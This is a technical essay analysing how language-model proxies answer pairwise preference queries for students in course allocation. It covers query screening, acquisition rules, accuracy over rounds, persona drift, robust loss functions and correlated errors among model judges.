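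A model screens the queries using the user's earlier remarks about which ones were difficult. It goes down the ranked list and stops at the first query it predicts she can answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly accepted 72% of the answerable queries and correctly rejected 62% of the others. Out of 100 highly ranked queries, it would therefore accept 31 of the 43 that the user could answer and 22 of the 57 that she couldn't. About 58% of the accepted queries (31 of 53) would then be answerable, which matches the rate that Mahmud and colleagues observed.

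Screening recovered most of what the acquisition function had lost, but it did no better than random selection on this measure. In a second test, with a household robot, users could answer only about a fifth of the highly ranked queries, and screening produced just two or three extra answers over 30 queries. Screening also depends on the model's accuracy. Mistral 7B accepted 65% of the answerable routing queries and 70% of the unanswerable ones, so screening with it would have slightly lowered the share of answerable queries.

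A school could use the same method to check whether a student's paragraph contains enough information to decide between two schedules. It would have to be careful about discarding queries that the paragraph can't settle, because they may reveal something important that the student forgot to mention.

### Four rules on the same course problem

Soumalias and colleagues compared the final schedules under each acquisition function, again setting the value from the form alone to 100:

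| Rule | Value of final schedule | Share of students better off |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 119.3 ± 6.5 | 74% |
| Boltzmann | 111.0 ± 8.9 | 60% |
| Infomax | 110.5 ± 8.1 | 66% |
| Random pairs | 109.9 ± 9.0 | 64% |

Double Thompson sampling gained nearly twice as much as any other rule. Random pairs did about as well as the other two rules, so roughly half of double Thompson sampling's gain came from having the proxy's answers at all, regardless of how the queries were chosen.

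Double Thompson sampling's lead over Boltzmann exploration is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and if we treat the runs as independent, the lead is 8.4 ± 11 points. A comparison matched student by student might be more precise, but the study doesn't include one.

The rules were also not tested on equal terms. Soumalias and colleagues first searched for the best combination of acquisition function and training settings, such as the learning rate, and the best one used double Thompson sampling. They then tested the other rules with those same settings. This could have hurt infomax in particular, because Dwaracherla and colleagues, who tuned each rule separately, found that infomax benefited from more training steps after each batch of answers, while the other rules eventually got worse.

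The search also used a simulated proxy that was equally likely to be wrong on every query. Near-ties were no harder than other pairs for this proxy, so picking many of them didn't put a rule at a disadvantage during the search. The final comparison used the real language model, and double Thompson sampling still did better, so any extra errors evidently didn't cancel its advantage. It's unclear whether there were extra errors, because the comparison doesn't include the language model's accuracy under each rule. If accuracy were clearly lower with double Thompson sampling than with random pairs, that would be good evidence that the more useful queries were also harder.

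## Accuracy from the first query to the last

In the course study, accuracy stayed roughly level throughout the querying. This needs an explanation, because there is a simple reason to expect it to fall.

### Why accuracy should fall

As the learner's estimates improve, it rules out poor schedules and compares the good ones that remain, which should be closer together in true utility. If the proxy errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, it will give more wrong answers as the gaps in utility narrow.

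Suppose the gap is 1.5 on each of the first hundred queries, half that on the second hundred, and half again on the third:

| Queries | Utility gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 101–200 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 201–300 | 0.375 | 59% |

The average over all 300 queries is 70%, close to the course proxy's 72%. Two proxies can therefore have similar overall averages even if one is steady and the other ends up not much better than chance. The difference matters to the student because the late queries compare schedules she might actually get.

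Under the same formula, a steady 72% requires a steady gap of about 0.94. Halving that gap would lower accuracy to 62%.

### What the course study measured

Soumalias and colleagues plotted the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B against the number of queries it had already answered, averaged over 100 simulated students. They describe the accuracy as "relatively constant," although they expected later queries to be harder because the learner had already improved. The plot's vertical axis runs from 40% to 100%, so a fall from 82% to 59% would have been obvious.

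A smaller decline is harder to rule out. Accuracy measured on only the latest query would rest on 100 answers, one from each student, and have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Pooling the first 50 queries, and separately the last 50, would give 5,000 answers in each group. The difference in accuracy between the groups would have a margin of error of about 2 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same student are correlated. Soumalias and colleagues do not report this comparison.

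They also don't specify whether each point covers only recent answers or all answers so far. A running average shows only half of a steady decline. If accuracy fell evenly from 76% to 68%, for example, the running average would end at 72%.

The curve stops at 300 queries, the rough number per student that Soumalias and colleagues give when they discuss costs. But their table of settings lists 500 as the best of the three query budgets they tried (200, 300 and 500), and the plot provides no evidence about accuracy between 300 and 500.

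The more serious limitation is that they did not measure whether the later queries were harder, for example by reporting the true utility gaps in each round. Accuracy could have stayed level because the proxy remained as accurate on harder queries, or because the queries never became harder.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Accuracy might rise from 64% to 80% for half of the students and fall from 80% to 64% for the others, and the curve would stay at 72%. Changes could also cancel out within one student's queries. The gaps may narrow, making the choices harder, while the queries move toward her favorite courses, which her description covers best. The prompt for writing descriptions calls for all the top-tier and middle-tier courses in the first paragraph, along with their overlaps and complements, but doesn't call for the lowest tier there. In one of the printed answers,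 the proxy found no stated preference for several courses.

### Perhaps the gaps stayed wide

Double Thompson sampling, the acquisition function in the main experiments, is designed to find good schedules, not pairs with similar utility. The two schedules it compares will usually be close in true utility only if the learner's estimates are good, and those estimates were still poor at the end.

We can work out roughly how poor. Among each student's best 10% of schedules, the proxy's answers cut the learner's mean squared error from 4,172 to 1,500, after correcting for any constant shift in the estimates. For two schedules drawn at random from that group, the typical error in the estimated gap is the square root of twice the mean squared error:

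before the queries: √(2 × 4,172) ≈ 91 points

after the queries: √(2 × 1,500) ≈ 55 points

Fifty-five points is about what one of the better low-priority courses is worth to the student in the printed example, so two schedules that the learner rates as equal could easily differ by that much. By another of the study's measures, the final estimates explained only about 14% of the variation in value among the best 10% of schedules. With estimates this imprecise, the learner can't reliably pick pairs of schedules that are nearly equal in value, even if its rule tends to favor them.

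This is only a rough guide, because double Thompson sampling does not draw its pairs at random. The typical error also fell by 40%, so the gaps may have narrowed somewhat. If wide gaps are the main explanation, the logged gaps should decline little, and accuracy should drop when the same proxy answers queries from a much better learner.

Part of the decline may also have happened before the curve begins. The learner starts from the student's course form, so it is unlikely to select the easiest queries even in round one. If so, the proxy should be more accurate on random pairs than on the learner's first queries.

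### Perhaps most errors have little to do with the gap

The toy model assumes that the proxy understands the description and only has trouble with close calls. But a proxy that attributes an overlap to the wrong pair of courses can get an easy query wrong. Suppose it misreads a share m of the queries so badly that it is effectively guessing, and follows the Bradley-Terry model on the rest. Then

accuracy = m/2 + (1 − m) / (1 + exp(−gap))

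Suppose m is 50%. Accuracy then falls only from 75% to 73% as the gap narrows from 6 to 3, which would be almost invisible on the published plot, but it falls from 66% to 55% as the gap narrows from 1.5 to 0.375. Misreading can therefore hide a decline only while the gaps are large enough that a careful reader would rarely be wrong.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The reasoning template raised accuracy by 12.7 points without adding anything to the descriptions, so many of the errors it removed must have come from poor reading or reasoning. In the pilot with o1, the error rate fell from about 28% to below 20%. If the pilot used similar queries, more than a quarter of Llama's wrong answers were avoidable with the same information. Ford and colleagues also found contradictions that remained after they averaged 15 answers to each question, so not all errors are random mistakes on close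 comparisons.

If misreading is the main cause, the proxy should make mistakes at gaps of all sizes, and many of those mistakes should involve the same few courses. A newer model that rarely misreads would be more accurate overall, but its accuracy might fall more visibly over the rounds, because most of its remaining errors would be on close calls. With m at zero, narrowing the gap from 3 to 1.5 lowers accuracy from 95% to 82%.

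### Perhaps the description was too coarse from the start

The proxy may also have been as accurate as the description allowed throughout. For the student with two high-priority courses, a proxy given only the tiers could answer at most 74% of random pairs correctly, although the o1 pilot suggests that the full descriptions allow higher accuracy.

But the ceiling should fall as the queries improve. If we again ignore overlaps and complements, all of this student's best schedules contain both high-priority courses. Once the learner compares only those schedules, the tiers no longer distinguish them, and a proxy that relied only on tiers would be right half the time. So a coarse description would also lead to a decline in accuracy, unless the learner had already reached those schedules when querying began. In that case, the proxy's 72% must have come from other details in the text, such as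 which courses go well together.

The experiment with shorter descriptions could help test whether missing detail is the main limit on accuracy. If it is, short descriptions should give about the same accuracy as long ones at first, then lower accuracy as the queries depend on finer differences. Soumalias and colleagues plotted accuracy by round for all three lengths, but they discuss only the averages.

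These explanations can all be partly true. The published curve shows that accuracy on the queries this learner chose did not collapse within 300 rounds. It is still unknown whether accuracy would hold up on queries known to be getting harder.

### Accuracy that rises with new remarks

In LILO, the system that optimizes settings using a user's remarks, the proxy labeled about 85% of pairs correctly in the first trial and over 90% in later ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues measured this on three versions of a standard synthetic test problem, with 16 random starting points.

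Unlike in the course study, the user keeps answering questions throughout. The simulated user answers two general questions about its goals before the first trial and two more in every trial, so the proxy has four replies to work from when it first labels pairs and 18 by the eighth trial. The later questions can also refer to specific results, which lets the user explain what is wrong with a disappointing one.

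Kobalczyk and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to the additional remarks, but the pairs also changed. The first trial produces eight results, which form 28 possible pairs. After eight trials there are 64 results and 2,016 possible pairs, and the newer results are generally better. On one version of the problem, the best utility found so far averaged 0.28 in the first trial and 0.69 in the eighth, on a scale from 0 to 1. An early failure and a late success can differ in utility far more than any two results from the first trial, which would make that pair easier to judge.

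The researchers could separate the two effects by having the proxy relabel the 28 pairs from the first trial using the remarks from the eighth. Any improvement would have to come from the remarks, because the pairs would be the same. The system already relabels old pairs as it goes along, so the experiment would need little extra work.

The simulated user is also unusually helpful because it is a language model with a written description of the true utility function, which keeps its replies consistent with the ground truth. Real users might contradict themselves in later trials or run out of things to say after the first few.

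If the remarks are responsible, a few follow-up questions could help the course system. After 100 rounds, for example, a school could show the student two schedules that the proxy had trouble with and ask her to pick one and explain why in a sentence. This would take her a minute or two and add information that the original paragraph lacks.

### A proxy that remembers its answers

So far, any change in accuracy has come from the queries or the user. A proxy that keeps the whole conversation in its prompt could also change its behavior as the conversation grows. The course proxy never sees its earlier answers, so its steady accuracy is not evidence that one that does would be equally stable.

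A memory of earlier answers could help a model answer consistently. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) points out that a simulated survey can match the real answer rates for each question and still contain individuals whose answers make no sense together. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating surveys, shows the model its earlier answers before each new question by default, to encourage consistent beliefs. A transcript like the one Huang and colleagues' auction proxies keep could also help a course proxy avoid circular choices.

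But consistency is only useful if the early answers were right. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and programming tasks, giving them either a complete request or an incomplete one that the user filled in over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full solution too soon and then rely on it too heavily. By analogy, a proxy that misread an overlap in its fifth answer might repeat the mistake in the next 295 answers because it could see its own earlier reasoning. LILO avoids this risk by discarding the old labels in every trial.

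The other danger is persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the person it was told to imitate. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models and continued the conversations for over 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point, so the questions were equally hard throughout.

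The models gradually behaved less like their assigned characters and more as they do with no character assigned. This happened faster when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks than when the conversation was about the character. Larger models also drifted, but less. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the instructions were still available to them.

A course proxy that drifted back to the default would answer more and more like a typical student. The proxy writes nearly 100,000 tokens of reasoning over 300 queries, which is comparable to the longest conversations in the study (60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model). If it kept all of that reasoning in its prompt, the student's paragraph would be a tiny part of the text by the end.

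### Does drift reach a direct question?

A model can drift from its persona in casual conversation and still answer direct questions about that persona correctly. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested this with models playing students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After every third turn of a nine-turn conversation, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire, and other models rated the symptoms visible in what it had just said.

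For students with strong symptoms, the ratings fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale during free conversation, while the questionnaire scores changed by only 0.1 points. When a fixed script kept bringing up relevant situations, the ratings also fell by only 0.1 points. Part of the drift in the free conversations may therefore come from a change of subject, since a student who has moved on to weekend plans has fewer chances to show trouble with homework.

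A comparison query is more like the questionnaire than like free conversation, because it is a direct question about the student's preferences. That is encouraging for proxies with a memory. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a questionnaire, about personality traits, and the answers moved toward the model's default over 100 rounds. Their models were older and their conversations much longer than the other study's. A run of 300 queries would be longer than the conversations in either study, and neither study tested models on choosing between two options for a user.

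Newer models still drift in free conversation, and quickly. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models playing similar students. With no intervention, the average symptom rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 within 28 turns, half of which were the student's. The researchers tried several remedies and measured how much each one slowed the decline after the first eight turns:

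| Remedy | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% |
| Full persona description repeated | 35–38% |
| Specific correction written by a monitoring model | 87% |

Repeating the description looks weak in this table partly because the researchers did it only a few times per conversation. When they repeated it on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points in intervals with a repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 in intervals without one. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep early decline. A course proxy with a memory could repeat the student's paragraph in every query, which would probably prevent much of the drift but add a few hundred words to each prompt.

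The specific correction worked best, but it would be harder to use for a proxy. The monitor compared the model's recent behavior with its behavior at the start of the conversation, which served as the target. Over a quarter of a course proxy's early answers are wrong, so they are not a reliable target.

Drift also depends on the subject and on training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of Qwen 3 32B over conversations of up to 15 turns and found slight drift in coding and writing but a lot in therapy and philosophy. The model had no other persona to maintain, so it was drifting away from its default character rather than back toward it. Comparing course schedules is probably more like coding than therapy. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated public meetings, additional training reduced the average change in speakers' recognizability from 0.128 to 0.080 on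 a scale from 0 to 1. Speakers in the trained models often became easier to recognize as the meeting went on, so a longer history doesn't always make a model less faithful.

### A test that could separate the causes

The course simulator has almost everything needed to find out why accuracy stays level. The main addition would be a fixed set of control pairs for each student, chosen before the first round. These could be 40 pairs of schedules, ten from each of four ranges of true utility gap. The proxy would answer them after every round, alongside the query the learner selected.

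The control answers must not reach the learner or stay in the proxy's memory, or they would change the process being tested. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations, shows how to prevent this. Before each turn, it asks the same fixed questions in a separate call that includes the conversation so far, then discards the answers. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues handled their questionnaires the same way.

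With 100 students, each set of 40 controls would give 4,000 answers and a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Asking all 40 after every round would take 12,000 extra calls per student, but asking them before the first round and after every 30th would take only 440.

For each query the learner chose, the researchers would also log the true gap, the learner's estimate of it, and whether the description contained enough information to decide. They could then calculate the accuracy to expect from the mix of gaps alone. Suppose the proxy gets 60% of close control pairs right and 84% of distant ones. If half of the learner's early queries and three-quarters of its late ones are close, expected accuracy drops from 72% to 66%. If observed accuracy were still 72% at the end, something else would be compensating for the narrower gaps.

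Finally, the proxy would run with and without memory. A fair comparison would record the 300 queries from the run without memory and give the same list to a proxy that keeps its transcript, because in two full runs, different answers would lead the learner to choose different queries. A third run could use the list in random order. If the queries from the end of the list are just as hard when they come early, the difficulty comes from the queries and not from the length of the conversation.

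The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | True gaps over time | Accuracy at a given gap | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps stay wide | Little change | Higher at wider gaps | Steady |
| Proxy misreads the text | May narrow | Similar at most gaps | Steady, with the same pairs wrong each time |
| Description is too coarse | May narrow | Low wherever the text can't decide | Steady, with guesses on the undecided pairs |
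| Proxy drifts from its user | Any pattern | Falls over time | Worsen only with memory on |

With memory off, the controls are mostly a safeguard. Each control prompt is identical every time, so the answers to it can change only by chance or because the provider has updated the model. Any other trend in accuracy would come from the learner's queries.

Schools could run a simpler version with real students, although nobody would know the true gaps. Each student would answer 20 of the proxy's early queries and 20 of its late ones, in mixed order. With 100 students, this would measure a change in accuracy to within about 3 points. But students also contradict themselves more on close pairs, so measured accuracy could fall even if the proxy were as good as before. Asking each student to repeat some of the early and late queries a week later would show how much of the decline came from the students'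 own inconsistency.

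## Learning a utility function from answers that are partly wrong

About 28% of the course proxy's answers are wrong, and the answers include no sign of which ones. The learner's other source of information, the student's form, also contains mistakes, so training has to use each source to correct the other.

### Ratings first, then comparisons

The learner trains each of its neural networks in two stages. The first stage uses schedules and the values that the student's form implies for them, and training reduces the average difference between the network's predictions and those values. The second stage uses the proxy's answers. The network predicts a value for each of the two schedules, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between these values into a probability, and training raises the probability of the schedule the proxy picked.

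This procedure comes from the 2022 design, in which students answered the comparison queries themselves. Soumalias and colleagues heavily penalized large network weights in the first stage to keep the network from reproducing mistakes in the form. They used a much lighter penalty in the second stage so that the comparison answers could correct what the network had learned from the form. They reasoned that people find comparisons easier than ratings and get fewer of them wrong.

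That reason is weaker for a proxy, though a proxy can still add information. When Budish and Kessler asked students to compare the schedule they had received with several others, the students' forms agreed with 84% of their choices, so a proxy that is right 72% of the time isn't obviously the better source. But each of those comparisons included a schedule already rated highly on the form, and the form is much less reliable for other pairs. On its own, it put only about 63% of all pairs in the right order.

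The 2022 design was sensitive to wrong answers. In its main setting, ten correct answers per student raised the average value of a schedule by 10.5%, but the gain was only 6.2% when 16% of the answers were wrong. The system kept a sorted list of schedules and inferred further comparisons from each one's position, so one wrong answer could lead to several wrong inferences. The proxy version drops the sorted list and changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

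### Why cross-entropy chases wrong answers

The usual loss for this kind of problem is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the learner assigned to the answer it received. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Training therefore works hardest on the answers that fit the current estimate worst. As Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) explain in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, this is useful when all the labels are right, because the surprising examples have the most to teach. When some labels are wrong, a network can end up fitting the errors. They proposed a family of losses with an adjustable setting, q, between 0 and 1:

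loss = (1 − p^q) / q

When q is close to 0, p^q is approximately 1 + q log p. Substituting this into the formula gives −log p, so cross-entropy is one end of the family. At the other end, q is 1 and the loss is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

We can see the effect by asking how strongly one answer pushes the estimated utility gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the push is p^q (1 − p):

| Probability the learner gave the answer | Cross-entropy | q = 0.3 | q = 1 |
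|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

All three losses have the same effect on the utility function when an answer is expected. When an answer is surprising, cross-entropy adjusts the function at almost full strength, while q = 1 leaves it nearly unchanged.

Ignoring surprising answers helps only if the learner's expectations are accurate. Suppose a student forgot to enter a serious overlap on her form. The learner will then be wrongly confident that she would like a schedule with that overlap, and a correct answer from the proxy will look like an error. A high q protects the learner from the proxy's mistakes, but it also makes mistakes in the form harder to correct.

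Zhang and Sabuncu found another drawback. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a network trained with q = 1 reached at most 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. All the labels were correct, so robustness to wrong labels could not help. They recommend a q between 0 and 1. Soumalias and colleagues searched nearly all of that range and chose 0.3.

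A stricter variant from Zhang and Sabuncu drops any example whose label has a probability below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. In a choice between two schedules, this would discard every answer that contradicts the learner's current estimate, which are the answers it needs to correct the form.

### The probability that fits best

Suppose the proxy answers queries about one pair of schedules many times and picks the better one 72% of the time, with independent errors. If the learner gives the better schedule a probability of x, its average loss is

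0.72 (1 − x^q)/q + 0.28 (1 − (1 − x)^q)/q

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

x / (1 − x) = (0.72 / 0.28)^(1 / (1 − q))

With cross-entropy, the exponent is 1 and x is 0.72, so the learner reproduces the proxy's error rate. With q at 0.3, the odds rise from 2.57 to 3.85 and x is about 0.79. As q approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and x approaches 1, so the learner treats the minority answers as mistakes.

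All three values are above one half, so each loss ranks the better schedule first. With unlimited answers about this pair, cross-entropy would get the order right too. But the school has only 300 answers, spread over many pairs, and about 84 of them are wrong. A flexible network can fit those 84 along with the rest. A robust loss should therefore help mostly by limiting how closely the network fits individual wrong answers.

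An experiment with handwritten digits supports this. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained networks on 10,000 pairs of digits, where larger digits had higher utility. They reversed a share of the labels at random and then tested how often the network gave the larger digit the higher value. Their "sigmoid loss" is the same as q = 1:

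| Labels reversed | Cross-entropy | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

The advantage was smaller when they trained a chatbot. With 30% of the labels reversed, the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to a reference answer rose from 57.0% to 62.8% on one dataset and from 81.5% to 83.9% on another. They also tried a method that corrects for a known error rate. Even when given the true rate, it scored 56.6% and 81.0%, no better than the ordinary loss, so knowing how many labels are wrong apparently doesn't help much without knowing which ones.

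In the course study, the robust loss raised the value of the final schedule by 19.3% over the form alone, and cross-entropy raised it by 8.3%. Both versions had the same computing time for tuning, so this is a fairer test than the comparison of acquisition functions. It covered only 50 simulated students, though the same 19.3% appears elsewhere in the study as an average over 100. Soumalias and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±6.5 points for the robust loss, but they show the interval for cross-entropy only in a plot. If that interval is about as wide, the difference between the two losses is 11 points, plus or minus 9. The robust loss probably improves on cross-entropy, but it might not double the gain.

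### Is 50% accuracy enough?

Soumalias and colleagues also prove that the student's true utility function minimizes the training loss as long as the proxy is right more than 50% of the time.

The argument rests on a theorem that Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) proved in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*. They call a loss symmetric if the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same constant, K. Let L be the loss when the answer is correct, so that the loss for the wrong answer is K − L. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the average loss is

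(1 − e) L + e (K − L) = (1 − 2e) L + eK

The last term is the same for every utility function, and 1 − 2e is positive when e is below one half. The utility function with the smallest loss on correct answers therefore also has the smallest loss on the partly wrong ones, although the errors shrink the differences in loss between good and bad utility functions.

The loss in the course system isn't symmetric, though. At q = 1, the two losses are 1 − p and p, which always add up to 1. At q = 0.3, they add up to 1.25 when p is one half and to 3.33 when p is 0 or 1. The proof cites Zhang and Sabuncu to show that the loss is symmetric, but they prove this only for q = 1. For lower values of q, they prove a limit on how much the errors can hurt.

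That limit is too loose to be much use here. With 28% errors and q at 0.3, the learner's average loss on correct answers could still exceed the best possible by as much as 1.32. A learner that knew nothing about the student and gave every answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of only 0.63, so the guarantee doesn't rule out doing worse than that.

The proof also treats all errors in a two-way choice as uniform. Such a query has only one wrong answer, but Ghosh and colleagues use "uniform" to mean that every query has the same chance of a wrong answer. If the chance varies, their theorem requires it to be below 50% on every query and requires a utility function that fits the correct answers with zero loss.

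A proxy with good average accuracy can easily fail the first requirement. Suppose it misreads one overlap, so it is always wrong on the 20% of queries that the overlap decides, and it is right on 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, but the learner will confidently learn the wrong thing about the overlap under any of these losses.

Some uneven errors are harmless because randomizing the order of the options evens them out. A proxy that favors the first schedule might be wrong on 10% of queries when the better schedule comes first and on 46% when it comes second. If a school randomizes the order, the error rate is 28% on every pair, which the theorem can handle. Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general result, but it assumes that position bias is equally strong for all pairs, and the bias tends to be stronger on close ones.

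Even with a symmetric loss and perfectly random errors, the proposition is slightly too strong. If every answer is correct and q is 1, doubling all of the student's utilities widens every gap, which raises the probability of every correct answer and lowers the loss. Her true utilities therefore can't minimize the loss. Nishimori and colleagues show that symmetric losses preserve the order of the utilities but not the sizes of the gaps, so the learner can recover only the order, which is enough for assigning courses.

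The most practical limitation is that the theorem concerns the average loss over unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a similar result should hold for a large enough sample, but leave the proof and the number of examples needed to future work. The course learner goes over a few hundred answers ten times, starting from an estimate based on a faulty form, so it isn't guaranteed to get near the minimum.

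### What random errors do to the final schedule

Soumalias and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy directly by replacing the language model with a simulated proxy. For each query, a random draw decided whether the answer would be right, with the same probability every time. They ran 1,000 simulations at each level of accuracy and set the value of the schedule from the form alone to 100:

| Accuracy | Value of final schedule | Better off | Worse off |
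|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 ± 1.8 | 84.5% | 14.6% |
| 65% | 118.0 ± 1.9 | 71.9% | 27.6% |
| 60% | 104.3 ± 1.8 | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| 55% | 85.8 ± 1.7 | 26.1% | 73.9% |

A straight line between the bottom two rows crosses 100 at about 59%. Below that, the student would do better if the school ignored the proxy and used only her form. At 55%, where the proposition would still apply, the proxy's answers make about three-quarters of students worse off. These errors are random in the way the theorem requires, so the harm must come from other parts of the setup, namely the asymmetric loss, the limited number of answers and the details of training.

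Poor answers would never make an ideal learner's estimates worse, because it could give them almost no weight. As the section on choosing queries explains, 300 answers with 55% accuracy carry at most about two bits of information, so they should barely change the estimates. But Soumalias and colleagues kept the training settings they had chosen for a proxy with about 72% accuracy, so the learner gave the answers too much weight and its estimates got worse.

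The 59% break-even point therefore depends on this system and its settings. A school that knew its proxy was weak could lower the break-even point by training more cautiously, though it would have less to gain. If students filled in the form more accurately, a proxy would need to be more than 59% accurate to avoid doing harm.

The top of the table is more encouraging, because it shows that a large number of answers can make up for their lower accuracy. In the same course simulation, 20 correct answers from the student herself raised the value of her schedule by 14.2%. Those answers contain at most 20 bits of information, while 300 answers with random errors and 72% accuracy can contain up to 43 bits.

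### Real errors seem to cost more than random ones

The simulated proxies provide a scale for judging the real ones. Soumalias and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results allow it. For each real proxy, we can find the accuracy at which purely random errors would have led to the same final value, again by drawing straight lines between the simulated results:

| Proxy and description | Measured accuracy | Final value | Equivalent random-error accuracy |
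|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long | 72.3% | 119.3 ± 6.5 | 66% |
| ChatGPT, long, written by Llama | 73.7% | 121.7 ± 8.8 | 67% |
| ChatGPT, long, written by ChatGPT | 72.1% | 120.7 ± 8.4 | 67% |
| Llama, medium | 71.7% | 110.4 ± 8.5 | 62% |
| Llama, short | 68.0% | 106.5 ± 8.3 | 61% |
| Llama, long, no reasoning template | 59.6% | 103.3 ± 6.7 | 60% |

In the main setup, the proxy was right 72.3% of the time, but its answers were about as useful as answers with random errors and 66% accuracy. The share of students who were better off, 74%, also matches what random errors at about 66% accuracy would produce. With short descriptions, the proxy was right 68.0% of the time, but its answers were about as useful as answers with random errors and 61% accuracy, which is just above the break-even point.

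The real proxies did worse than a proxy whose errors fall anywhere, which suggests that some of their errors involve large gaps in value or repeatedly push the learner in the same wrong direction. A misread overlap would do both. If the proxies had mostly failed on close calls, they should have done better, because mixing up two schedules of nearly equal value does the student little harm.

The strength of the evidence for a shortfall relative to random errors varies by setup. For the main setup, the confidence interval runs from 112.8 to 125.8, or from about 63% to just under 70% on the random-error scale, which is slightly below the measured 72.3%. The evidence is stronger for the medium and short descriptions, where the final values are about 16 points lower than random errors would predict. For the two ChatGPT setups, chance could explain the shortfall. The proxy without the reasoning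 template shows no shortfall, perhaps because more of its mistakes were random.

The results for each simulated accuracy also come from 1,000 runs, while those for the real proxies come from only 50 to 100. Another experiment in the study shows how much a small sample can matter. Soumalias and colleagues varied the severity of the students' mistakes on the form, and the final value should have risen smoothly as the mistakes became more severe. Instead it was 106.1 with slightly milder mistakes than normal, 119.3 at the normal level and 113.1 with slightly more severe ones. The main result may therefore be slightly high by chance. If the true value is closer to 110, real errors do even more harm than the table implies.

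The choice of settings favored the random errors, because Soumalias and colleagues had also used simulated proxies to tune the learner, with only ten runs for each combination. They justified the equal error rate by noting that the real proxy's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, but accuracy can still vary a lot between pairs. A learner tuned on the real proxy's answers might have handled them better, which would narrow the gap.

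Differences between students could also explain some of the gap, because each extra point of accuracy raises the final value less at the top of the scale than in the middle. If half the students had proxies with 60% accuracy and half had proxies with 70%, the average final value would be 115.4, compared with 118.0 if everyone's proxy had 65%. The real proxies probably vary in this way, since some descriptions are surely clearer than others, whereas the simulated proxies had the same expected accuracy for every student.

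The cleanest way to settle this would be to measure the real proxy's accuracy for each student, then run a simulated proxy with the same accuracy for that student. Any remaining difference in the final schedules would come from which queries the real proxy gets wrong.

### Why asking again doesn't fix a misreading

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes most independent errors, but not the errors that a proxy repeats every time. The proxy that always misreads one overlap makes both kinds of error. On the 80% of queries that don't depend on the overlap, taking the majority of five answers raises accuracy from 90% to 99%. On the other 20%, all five answers are wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 72% to 79%, and more repetitions can't raise it above 80%.

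Repeating a query may even make the remaining errors more dangerous. A system that weights answers by their consistency will give full weight to unanimous answers based on the misread overlap, and less weight to some correct answers that the proxy gave less consistently.

Using several different models is more promising, because they may not share the same misreadings. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, combined five small models to label texts such as news stories and film reviews. They asked each model the same question several times and recorded how consistent its answers were. A small program, trained on 50 examples with known labels, then learned how much to rely on each model. A classifier trained on the combined labels did about as well as one trained on human labels.

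Qi and colleagues also gave less weight to any label that contradicted the classifier's own earlier prediction. For a course learner, this would have the same drawback as a high q, because it would reduce the weight of the proxy's corrections to the form as well as the proxy's errors.

A news story contains the evidence for its own label, so a second model has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. But if a student's paragraph leaves out that two courses overlap, five models would probably all make the same wrong assumption, and the school would need some answers from the student herself to discover the mistake.

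## Systematic bias, and combining model answers with human ones

When five models read the same incomplete paragraph, the missing information can lead them all to the same mistake. Models also share mistakes when the options contain all the information they need, even if the models were built by different companies.

### Errors that models share

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, which they made by giving five small open models two different prompts each. The judges worked through RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers with a known better answer in each pair. For every two judges, the researchers calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same pairs. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into the number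 of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these ten judges it gives about 3.5.

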